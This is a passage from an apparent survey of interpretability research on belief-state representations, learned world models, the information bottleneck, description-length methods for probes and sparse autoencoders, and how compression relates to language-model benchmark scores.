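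For sources that change state, each symbol x has a matrix Tₓ. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. If η is the belief state, written as a row of numbers, the update is

new η = η Tₓ ÷ (the sum of the entries of η Tₓ).

In the example, the matrix for 0 has 0.9 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the source also switched states 10% of the time after emitting a symbol, the belief after one 0 would be 0.75 instead of 0.82.

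Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 can be sure that the random bit comes next, followed by a 0. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both observers give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0. For the symbol after that, the first observer gives 0 a 100% chance and the second gives it a 25% chance.

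### A fractal in the activations

When a source has three hidden states, a belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point. For a source called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols, the points that the belief can reach form a fractal. The update for each symbol squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region, and repeated updates create the same pattern at ever finer scales. The ideal predictor needs infinitely many belief states, although the source has only three states. Predicting the data is therefore more complex than producing them, as in the cellular automaton experiments with hidden cells.

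Shai's team trained a small transformer on Mess3 and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which had 64 entries in this network. Every layer reads the list and adds to its values. The researchers used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these 64 numbers that came closest to the three correct beliefs. They plotted the results and saw the fractal.

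A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern by chance, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

Even so, Mess3 is a weak test. Its belief states can be calculated from the next-symbol probabilities, so any network that predicts Mess3 well must contain that information somewhere near its output. The team's other source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It is a more informative test because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-symbol probabilities.

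The regression failed on the network's last layer but worked on all the layers combined. The researchers then compared the distances between the network's representations of belief states with the distances between the true belief states, and with the distances between the true next-symbol probabilities. The true belief states accounted for most of the variation (R² = 0.95), and the next-symbol probabilities for much less (0.31). The network therefore represented states differently even when they differed only in what they implied for later symbols, although it was trained only to predict the next one. It makes a prediction at every position, so a distinction that doesn't help predict the next symbol may lower the loss a few symbols later.

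However, good prediction doesn't require a linear representation of the beliefs. Someone else set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves the two-bit task perfectly without one. The team found empirically that networks trained in the usual way do represent the beliefs linearly, but tested only sources with three to five states and two or three symbols.

### Sources made of several parts

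Belief states grow quickly with the number of sources. To follow five independent sources with three states each, a predictor could keep a probability for each of the 243 combinations of states, which takes 242 numbers because the probabilities sum to 1. It could also keep a separate belief about each source, which takes two numbers per source, or 10 in total. Because the sources are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities, so the predictor loses no information by keeping only the 10 numbers.

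Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which version networks learn. They merged the outputs of five such sources into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so that the token's form didn't reveal its parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas the combined version would have needed 135. Each source had its own directions in the residual stream, at nearly right angles to the others. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the combined version, but a network with 480, which was enough, gave similar results.

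The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are real, so the beliefs about the five sources become linked, and keeping a separate belief about each source is no longer quite accurate. The networks still used about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. Where the noise was heavy, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. The researchers interpret this as a built-in preference for separate parts. The separate parts may also be the easiest pattern to learn and lower the loss fastest.

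In these sources, each part's belief corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of its next symbol. The experiment therefore shows how networks arrange predictive information but doesn't test for information about later symbols.

### Sentences built from a hierarchy

Language has structure on several levels, from words to phrases to whole sentences. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated artificial sentences with a similar structure. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and four rounds of this produce a 16-word sentence. Each symbol has four possible expansions, and no two symbols on the same level share one.

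The ideal predictor for such sentences is belief propagation, which passes probabilities up from the words to the higher symbols and back down to the next word. Suppose symbol X can become "a b" or "c d", and symbol Y can become "a d" or "c b". After the word "a", either symbol is possible. If the earlier words make X 80% likely, the next word is "b" with probability 0.8.

Doshi and colleagues made pairs of languages that share the upper levels of the hierarchy but have different words and different rules at the lower levels. Two sentences are translations if they share the upper levels. If a network's layers carry out the steps of belief propagation in order, its representations of translations should be most similar in the middle layers, where the shared symbols are. Trained transformers showed this pattern, even when the researchers trained a separate network on each language. A pretrained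 language model with 7 billion parameters showed a similar pattern for English and Polish.

The theory also led to a new prediction. If we subtract from each layer whatever a linear formula can predict from the layer before, the remainder should be more alike across languages. This was true in pretrained models as well.

The agreement is less impressive because the theory has some freedom to fit the data. The researchers assumed that beliefs fade by half at each layer once the network has used them, and they chose that rate because it matched the trained networks better. Depending on the training data, some networks looked more like a shortcut version of the algorithm.

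### Changing what a network believes

The experiments described so far are correlational. They show that the activations contain information about the beliefs, but a network might compute this information and never use it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the belief inside the network and see whether the predictions change to match.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, did this with pairs of simple agents, each with its own hidden states and each taking the other's output as input. A transformer trained on both streams of symbols had separate beliefs about the two agents, which linear regression recovered almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those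 an ideal predictor would make with the new belief. Partial changes to the belief gave intermediate predictions, as expected if the network computes its output from the belief. The intervention did not work this way for some of the other sources they tried.

They also trained networks on up to five agents passing messages in a circle. A combined belief about five agents would take 59,048 numbers, compared with 40 for separate beliefs. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions the networks used was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs. When the researchers hid the actions of one agent in a pair, the beliefs about the two agents became entangled, so the ideal predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The networks' activations also spread out, from 16 dimensions to 27 on average.

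Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any two streams of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other, and the same data may allow several such descriptions. So a network's separate beliefs may not correspond to the separate agents that produced its data.

All of these networks were small and trained on the source itself. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six ordinary language models with up to 9 billion parameters. With no further training, they gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", from a hidden Markov source. The model had to work out the source's rules as it read, while keeping track of the source's current state. Its predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

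Across 40 sources, linear regression recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For most sources from two of the four families, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-letter probabilities could account for. Activations from sequences with only short-range patterns also scored surprisingly well, so the high R² values partly reflect features largely unrelated to any particular source. The researchers had also chosen sources that language models predict well.

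When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief over the last ten letters, the models' predictions shifted to match the new belief. In the later layers, the altered models often predicted about as accurately as the unaltered ones. Inserting an unrelated belief had no such effect. This is good evidence that the models use these activations to predict the next letter. The evidence is weaker for the part of the belief state that matters only for later letters. They could change that part without changing the next-letter probabilities, and the change carried over to later layers, but they couldn't establish whether it affected later predictions.

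### Accurate orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his laws also apply to cannonballs and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws.

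"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a transformer with 109 million parameters trained on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. It was then trained further on a small number of examples of the force on each planet. If it had already learned Newtonian mechanics, those examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces well, but its predictions were poor.

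In a larger version of the test, the researchers searched for a short formula that would reproduce the network's predicted forces. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A model given the true masses and positions recovered the correct law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn the bins' order from the data. Liu and colleagues found that the published model had learned this order only roughly (R² = 0.86). Without accurate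 positions, a network can't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

They then trained transformers on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, adding a little noise to the inputs so that errors wouldn't build up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received as input.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
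| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, there is little choice but to work with forces. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

so the acceleration is the only thing left to work out. With a hundred positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue it. The networks with longer contexts also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A lower prediction error therefore went with Kepler's description, and the researchers got Newton's only by withholding data.

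This reply doesn't fully answer the original criticism. Liu and colleagues looked for the force with linear regression, while Vafa's team tested whether a network could apply its knowledge to a new task.

### Why a transformer may not keep track of the state

Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on the board game Othello and on a marker that moves left and right along a line of up to five positions. They trained networks to predict the next move, then trained them further on small data sets with arbitrary labels that depended only on the current board or position. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that have led to the same board, and usually different answers for different boards. Each property is scored separately, and a perfect score is 1.

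In Othello, the networks' top choice was a legal move about 90% of the time. Yet the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while the same network without training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the transformer more inclined to rely on the board when learning new tasks.

The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained them to reconstruct the current board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. This seems to conflict with the argument about belief states, since two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later.

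*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. A transformer can look back at the whole sequence whenever it makes a prediction, while a recurrent network has to rely on a small hidden state. The transformer can therefore work out what it needs for each prediction from the list of moves, without ever storing the complete board in one place. On the line with five positions, where every network always chose legal moves, an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 in Vafa's tests, compared with 0.48 and 0.68 for the transformer.

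Teoh and colleagues train a transformer with a second objective alongside next-token prediction. A small extra network has to predict the transformer's next internal state, at its last layer, from the current state and the next token. They prove that if both predictions are perfect, the internal state is a belief state, which means it contains everything the past reveals about the future. This follows because the current state gives the probabilities of the next token, the state and that token together give the next state, and repeating these steps gives the probabilities of every possible continuation. Ordinary training optimizes only next-token prediction. The researchers report better results on tests of planning and reasoning. The extra network can also draft several tokens ahead, which makes text generation up to 3.3 times faster.

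### The same picture from different networks

Networks can also differ internally when their outputs are the same for every possible input. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Each unit inside the network also has a value for every pixel, so its activity can be viewed as a picture too.

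Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked over many generations. The researchers trained other networks with SGD to draw the same pictures. In the evolved network that draws a butterfly, most units show simple, symmetrical patterns. In the SGD-trained network for the same picture, the patterns are irregular, and few share the symmetry of the wings. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, in which the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places and features that should be independent affect each other. When the researchers varied the weights, one meaningful feature of the picture changed at a time much more often in the evolved networks than in the SGD-trained ones.

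They hypothesise that large language models have the same problem and that it limits how well the models generalise and learn new things, but a network that draws one butterfly is very different from a language model. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues cite their own result, in which ordinary training separated five sources neatly, as a reason for optimism.

In a follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues reward a network for regular activations. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the first one's activations, and the first is trained to make this easy while also doing its own task. With this addition, SGD produced much more orderly butterfly networks. On division modulo 97, a standard task for studying grokking, adding the reward to the usual weight penalty cut the number of training steps a transformer needed to solve new problems by a factor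 of about 12. This count excludes the work of training the second network. Another follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), argues that orderly networks forget less of what they have learned when trained on something new.

### When the correct grammar is not the best fit

Formal languages, sets of strings defined by exact rules, are an even stricter test, because a network either follows the rule for strings of every length or it doesn't. One of the simplest is aⁿbⁿ, any number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which requires a network to count in order to predict where a string ends.

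Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimise the size of the network plus its errors on the data. The networks learned aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, several related languages and addition, often with 100% accuracy. They were small enough for the researchers to see how they worked and prove they were correct on inputs of any length.

Log-loss alone may not lead to such a network. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) reports that the correct solution for a simple formal language is not an optimum of the usual training objective, but becomes one when MDL replaces that objective.

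No predictor can have a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, but a network can have a lower training loss, because training minimises the loss on a finite sample. Suppose that after each a, the source is equally likely to add another a or to begin the b's. In a sample of 1,000 strings, perhaps only one gets as far as ten a's, and its next letter is b. The correct grammar gives that b a probability of 1/2, so encoding it takes 1 bit. A network with the false rule "after ten a's, always b" saves that bit and has a lower training loss. MDL also counts the bits needed to describe the rule, and describing this one takes more than 1 bit, so adding it increases the total.

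A larger sample would expose this rule, but similar errors could go undetected on longer strings. Only about one string in a billion has more than 30 a's. If a network counts correctly up to 30 and then incurs 100 extra bits of loss on every longer string, its average loss rises by about a ten-millionth of a bit per string. No practical amount of data would reveal the difference, even though the network has not learned the rule.

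*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) continues this line of work. Its method may be hard to extend to large models because SGD needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights, and a network's description length jumps when a connection appears or disappears.

### Why the results differ

Networks are more likely to learn a structure if ignoring it would raise their training loss. A predictor that loses track of the hidden state in Mess3 makes worse predictions almost immediately. With the orbit data, failing to learn the forces raises the loss much less. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet follows practically the same orbit as one with twice its mass. A network can therefore predict positions well without representing the mass, which it would need for the force. The butterfly networks trained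 on every pixel of the picture, so they had no unseen pixels to predict, and once the colours were right, a symmetrical design could not lower the loss any further.

When several solutions predict equally well, which one a network learns depends on the training process. Representing beliefs about five independent sources jointly or separately gives exactly the same loss, and SGD produced the separate representation. For the butterfly picture, it produced a disordered network, although an orderly one existed. One possible reason for the difference is that the five sources appear in every token and in many combinations, so a network that treats them separately learns faster from the start, while a single picture offers no such advantage. Limiting the context, making activations compressible and penalizing network size all changed which solution training produced.

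Some of the disagreement also comes from the tests. Linear regression can find a quantity that a network never uses, and Vafa and colleagues point out that several different descriptions of the state may be recoverable from the same activations. Further training on a new task can miss knowledge that the network has. This training changes the weights, and a poor result may mean that a few examples were not enough to connect existing knowledge to the new task. Earlier researchers had recovered the Othello board from the activations of networks trained on the game, while Vafa's networks failed to build on the board when trained on a new task, but both findings can be true of the same network.

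## Information measures applied to a network's insides

Many researchers think that a network's layers compress the input much as JPEG compresses an image. JPEG discards details that people hardly notice, and the layers would drop whatever they don't need for the prediction. Other researchers treat an explanation of a network as a code for it, and prefer the explanation with the shortest total length. Both groups speak of compression, but how much of the input a network discards doesn't determine how long its explanation is.

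### The information bottleneck

Mutual information measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. If X is a network's input and T is the activity of one layer, then

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X given T),

which is the uncertainty about the input minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the activity. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues used this quantity to define the best summary of X for predicting a target Y. Their information bottleneck minimises

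I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β is the number of bits about the input that we are willing to keep for one more bit about the target.

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured both terms in small networks during training. The networks had to sort the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes of about equal size. A layer that responded differently to every pattern would contain 12 bits of information about the input, and a layer that kept only the class would contain 1. To estimate how much each layer contained, the researchers divided each neuron's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and checked which patterns put the layer's neurons in the same bins.

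Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases of training across 50 networks with different random starting weights. In the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the class. Over the next several thousand passes, the layers lost information about the input and ended up close to the theoretical optimum. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to the randomness of SGD, which keeps changing the weights after the error has nearly stopped falling. They believed this phase largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the second phase also removed information about the class, which fits their explanation poorly.

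### Why the result depends on the bins

These networks contain no randomness once training is over, so the same input always produces the same activity. For almost any weights, different inputs also produce different activity, even if only slightly, so the exact activity determines the input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true mutual information is therefore 12 bits in every layer throughout training. When they made the bins smaller, the measured curves flattened out at 12 bits. For continuous inputs, the true mutual information is infinite, because an exact real number has endlessly many digits.

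The number of patterns that shared a bin changed during training. Each neuron took a weighted sum of its inputs and applied tanh, which flattens out towards −1 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, inputs of 1 and 2 give 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into different bins. With a weight of 5, they give 0.9999 and 0.999999996, which both fall into the last bin. As the weights grow, more activity falls into the outermost bins and the measured information drops.

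Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updating a 2018 conference paper), replaced tanh with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The second phase, compression, then disappeared. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU under a different estimation method. The researchers also trained tanh networks without randomness, computing every step from the full data set, and these compressed about as much as networks trained with SGD.

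Saxe and colleagues also found no consistent link between compression and generalisation. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed but still overfitted. None of their linear networks compressed, though some generalised well and others badly.

Goldfeld and colleagues made the original question answerable by adding a little random noise to every neuron during and after training. The noise blurs similar activity patterns together, so the layer actually loses some ability to tell inputs apart, and the mutual information is finite. A tanh network with this noise did compress, and reached 97% accuracy on new patterns. Another, trained with a penalty that kept its neurons away from the flat ends of tanh, hardly compressed at all and reached 98%. The second network shows that generalisation is possible with hardly any compression, though a one-point difference between two networks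 can't show that compression does harm.

Some of the theory still holds. In the noisy networks, the information fell when inputs of the same class moved into tight clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues found such clusters in ordinary networks too, and binning is a usable measure of them. Networks also learn to ignore useless inputs. In a task that Saxe and colleagues set with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while total information about the input kept growing. But the fall happened while the network was learning the task, with no separate phase afterwards.

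Later measurements have not established the two phases as a general law. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used noisy layers and found no clear large-scale compression phase. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026), Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi asked the narrower question of how much of a layer's input a linear formula can reconstruct from its output in image networks. In seven of nine networks, the share of the variance it could reconstruct fell from nearly all in the first layer that combines neighbouring positions to between 10% and 40% in the last such layer. The most consistent predictor of this loss was the number of values a layer outputs relative to the number of directions in which its input varies. The effect of training, measured against layers with random weights, differed between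 networks. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the shape of the network.

### Language models as lossy compressors

Transformers are also deterministic, and strictly speaking they lose no information about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard transformer with random starting weights, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, before and after training. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six language models. Their algorithm also recovers a prompt word for word from the activations of a single layer. At each position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the recorded activations, then moves to the next position. Rounding can break the guarantee because it may make two slightly different activations identical.

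A claim that language models forget must therefore rely on a coarser measurement. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) use a soft form of binning in *Learning is Forgetting*. They scale each activation vector to the same length, compare its direction with 100 random directions, and assign most of its weight to the nearest ones. From these assignments they estimate how much information the activations carry about the current token and about the next one. They divide the second estimate by the first and call the result optimality, which is highest when a model keeps only what helps it predict.

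In OLMo2 7B, an open model with many saved checkpoints, information about the next token rose first. Later, as the log-loss levelled off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token stayed high. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase, then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the optimum. Pythia 6.9B was still gaining information late in its training, probably because it had been trained on far less text.

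Across 47 models, optimality correlated at 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. On the one benchmark that tests whether models follow precise instructions, the correlation was 0.07. Conklin and colleagues also measured how much the activations reveal about which of two answers human raters preferred. This measure predicted the average scores better, with a correlation of 0.76, which may be partly because the raters often preferred the more correct answer.

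"Optimal" is a strong word for what Conklin and colleagues measured. They replace the true bottleneck limit with a simpler line, on which the two kinds of information are equal, and acknowledge that this line is generally looser. In their main measurement, they also count only the current token as the input, although the model predicts from the whole context. Contexts of two to four tokens gave a similar two-phase pattern, but longer ones are too rare in the data to measure. They hold the data and method constant and rely on comparisons between models, which is reasonable but doesn't settle whether another kind of binning would rank the models the same way.

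Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, study how models group words into concepts. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from 1970s psychology studies in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. They then clustered the items by how close their representations are in each of more than 40 models. The clusters matched the human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were much worse at capturing typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, but for most models the correlation with the human ratings was below 0.2.

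Shani and colleagues measure efficiency by adding the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about the item to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group. A lower total means greater efficiency. If 48 items fall into eight equal groups, for example, the first part is 3 bits. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories, and the researchers conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep richer concepts.

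However, the comparison favours the models, because the distances are between points in the models' own activations, and the clustering method, k-means, works by making these distances small. People did not choose the human categories to minimise these distances. The score also had no clear relation to MMLU results (correlation −0.20). This doesn't contradict the 0.52 that Conklin and colleagues found, because clustering nouns tightly and holding little information about the current token are different properties.

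It may also be useful for a general-purpose model to keep information that the current question doesn't require. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to models that process both pictures and text, and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Simple classifiers could also recover the sphere's size and material and the colours of other objects from the models' internal activations, almost without error. The models' scores for "Yes" and "No" contained mainly information relevant to the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that the bottleneck defines the best summary for one particular target, and that it is unclear what that target would be for a model that might have to answer any follow-up question.

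### Probes and random labels

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. High accuracy is weak evidence that the activations represent the property in any organised way, because the probe may have memorised the labels during its own training. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) therefore measure the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

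They tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes for parts of speech. For comparison, they used a control task by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in which each word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Code lengths are in thousands of bits. Encoding the tags without a model would take about 5 million bits.

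| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This is probably because a word's random tag never changes, whereas its real tag can depend on context, as with "run", which can be a noun or a verb. The code length was still shorter for the real tags, since memorising a separate random tag for each word takes a more complicated probe. A prequential code, which is shorter when the probe learns from few examples, gave the same ranking, and the results were stable across ten probe designs.

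The method is still in use, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A short code shows that a property is easy to read from the activations. Showing that the network uses the property requires an intervention, as with belief states.

### Dictionaries of features

A probe looks for a property that someone has chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds candidate properties without labels. It is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training usually penalises both the reconstruction error and the amount of feature activity.

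These penalties can reward splitting features needlessly. Suppose a network processes pictures that have one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, and represents each picture as a colour direction plus a shape direction. A dictionary of 20 features can reconstruct every picture's activations exactly, with two features active at a time. A dictionary of 100 features, one for each combination such as "red square", can do the same with one feature active at a time. If the penalty counts active features, it is lower for the larger dictionary, even though that dictionary doesn't show that colour and shape vary independently.

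The advantage disappears when we count bits. Naming one of ten colours and one of ten shapes takes 3.32 + 3.32 = 6.64 bits, the same as naming one of 100 combinations. The larger dictionary contains five times as many directions, so the total description is longer.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde and Pearce, 2024) proposes judging sparse autoencoders by description length. On handwritten digits, the best features by this measure represented substantial line segments. Dictionaries of whole memorised digits and dictionaries of tiny fragments both did worse. A dictionary that stored all 60,000 training digits could identify any of them in 16 bits, but it would be as long as the data set.

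Ayonrinde and Pearce also require that people can understand each feature separately from the others. A short description doesn't guarantee this. For example, a zip file is a short description of a document, but people can't read it.

### Dividing up the weights

Features describe a network's activations, but the weights contain the instructions for computing them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. The ideal components give the shortest description of the network's behaviour per data point, when each description includes only the components the network uses on that data point.

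Suppose a network's weights take a million bits to describe and contain 50 unrelated skills of equal size, and each input requires one skill. If we treat the network as a single block, we need all million bits to explain any one output. If we divide it by skill, we need 20,000 bits for the relevant component and about 6 more to identify it. Halving every skill would not reduce the total further, because each input would still need both halves and we would have to identify two components instead of one. The measure therefore favours simple, seldom-used parts without rewarding endless division.

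Finding the shortest description is too hard, so the method trains the components using an approximation. It also has to estimate which components an input uses. It does this by attribution, calculating how strongly each component affects the output. If this estimate is wrong, a component the network depends on may look unused, and the description will be short because it leaves that component out.

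### When a short explanation is wrong

All these methods rely on the minimum description length principle, which *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) presents as a general theory of inductive inference. When the data are a network's activations or outputs, the shortest description depends on what the description language can express. Suppose a layer contains two random bits as separate numbers, and we want to know if it represents whether they differ. A linear probe can do no better than guessing, with a log-loss of 1 bit per label. A probe with one hidden layer can learn the rule from a few examples and then predict every label with almost no loss. The layer is the same in both cases, so whether we say it represents the property depends on the probe we choose.

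The length of an explanation also depends on how much error is tolerated. A model meant to return the largest of several numbers might do so on 99% of inputs and give answers with no pattern on the other 1%. "It returns the largest number" is a very short explanation. Adding a list of the exceptions could make it thousands of times longer, so anyone who tolerates 1% error will leave the list out. The short explanation is good enough for estimating average accuracy, but it doesn't help find out when the model fails.

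A short description can also match a network's outputs but misdescribe how the network produces them. For example, a compact, symmetrical program could draw the Picbreeder butterfly, but an accurate description of the disordered network trained with SGD to draw it would have to be longer.

### Proofs that use an explanation

One way to guard against convenient but false explanations is to base a proof on them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this on small transformers with one attention layer that return the largest of several numbers. The goal is to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy with as little computation as possible.

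Four numbers between 0 and 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but ten numbers would give more than 10¹⁸ inputs, too many to run. Suppose we think the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it. We can check for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers whether the larger one gets enough extra attention, and for each of the 64 numbers whether the model copies it correctly. Together these checks can guarantee the right answer on a huge number of inputs we never run.

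Because the checks use the model's real weights, a wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false. The researchers found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the model leads to shorter proofs. They also found that more faithful explanations give guarantees closer to the model's true accuracy. A proof therefore tests both the length of an explanation and its accuracy. There is a trade-off between the two, since a shorter proof usually has to leave more of the model's behaviour unexamined. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for evaluating mechanistic explanations from any source and cites two later papers on compact proofs.

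The original experiments cover only a toy task, and the proofs didn't reveal anything qualitatively new about the models. The researchers also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. The main obstacle is what they call compounding structureless errors, small deviations from the explanation that follow no pattern. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the deviations add up in the same direction. With 100 deviations of 0.01 each, the worst-case total is 1, while deviations with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1. The researchers suggest that future work might instead use guarantees about the typical case, which would be less certain than a proof.

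## Loss and capability compared across language models

The claim that compression measures intelligence can be tested without looking inside a network. Researchers have measured how well many language models compress the same text and found that the results correlate strongly with the models' scores on other tasks. But some of the largest gains in ability since 2023 came with almost no change in log-loss.

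### Thirty-one models near a straight line

Earlier studies mostly compared loss and benchmark scores within one family of models, which share a design, a tokenizer and training data. Huang and colleagues compared 31 public models from different organisations. They used only base models, because a model fine-tuned to answer questions no longer predicts ordinary text well. For each of three areas they collected about 100 million characters of recent text: web pages for knowledge and common sense, GitHub code for programming, and research papers for mathematics. They gave every model a context of 1,900 tokens.

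Across 12 benchmarks, the average score had a correlation of −0.93 with bits per character, and about −0.95 within each area. The correlation is negative because better models need fewer bits. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Changing the wording of the questions can change a score by that much.

The correlation between compression and benchmark scores depends on which text the models compress. It was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or general-knowledge scores with the compression of code. On MMLU, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks, which are closer to the exam questions.

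Three Qwen models scored much higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. They gave suspiciously high probabilities to even the least predictable words of two benchmarks, a sign that they had trained on the questions, so the researchers left them out of the fit. Excluding them is reasonable, but it strengthens the reported correlation. DeepSeek's coding models also scored higher than predicted, and the researchers suspected task-specific training data but couldn't confirm it. Training aimed at a benchmark can evidently raise a model's score on it without a matching improvement in compression.

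A straight line also can't fit the scores at every level of ability, since no score can exceed 100% and the weakest models all score close to chance. Huang and colleagues tested only well-trained models and warn that the result may not apply to models that don't yet have the ability being tested.

### A curve for code

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer coding models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and at first found no clear relation. One reason was that base models can often solve a problem but don't return the answer in the required form. On one benchmark, the grading program could not extract any code from 136 of the answers given by StarCoder2-3B, a small model.

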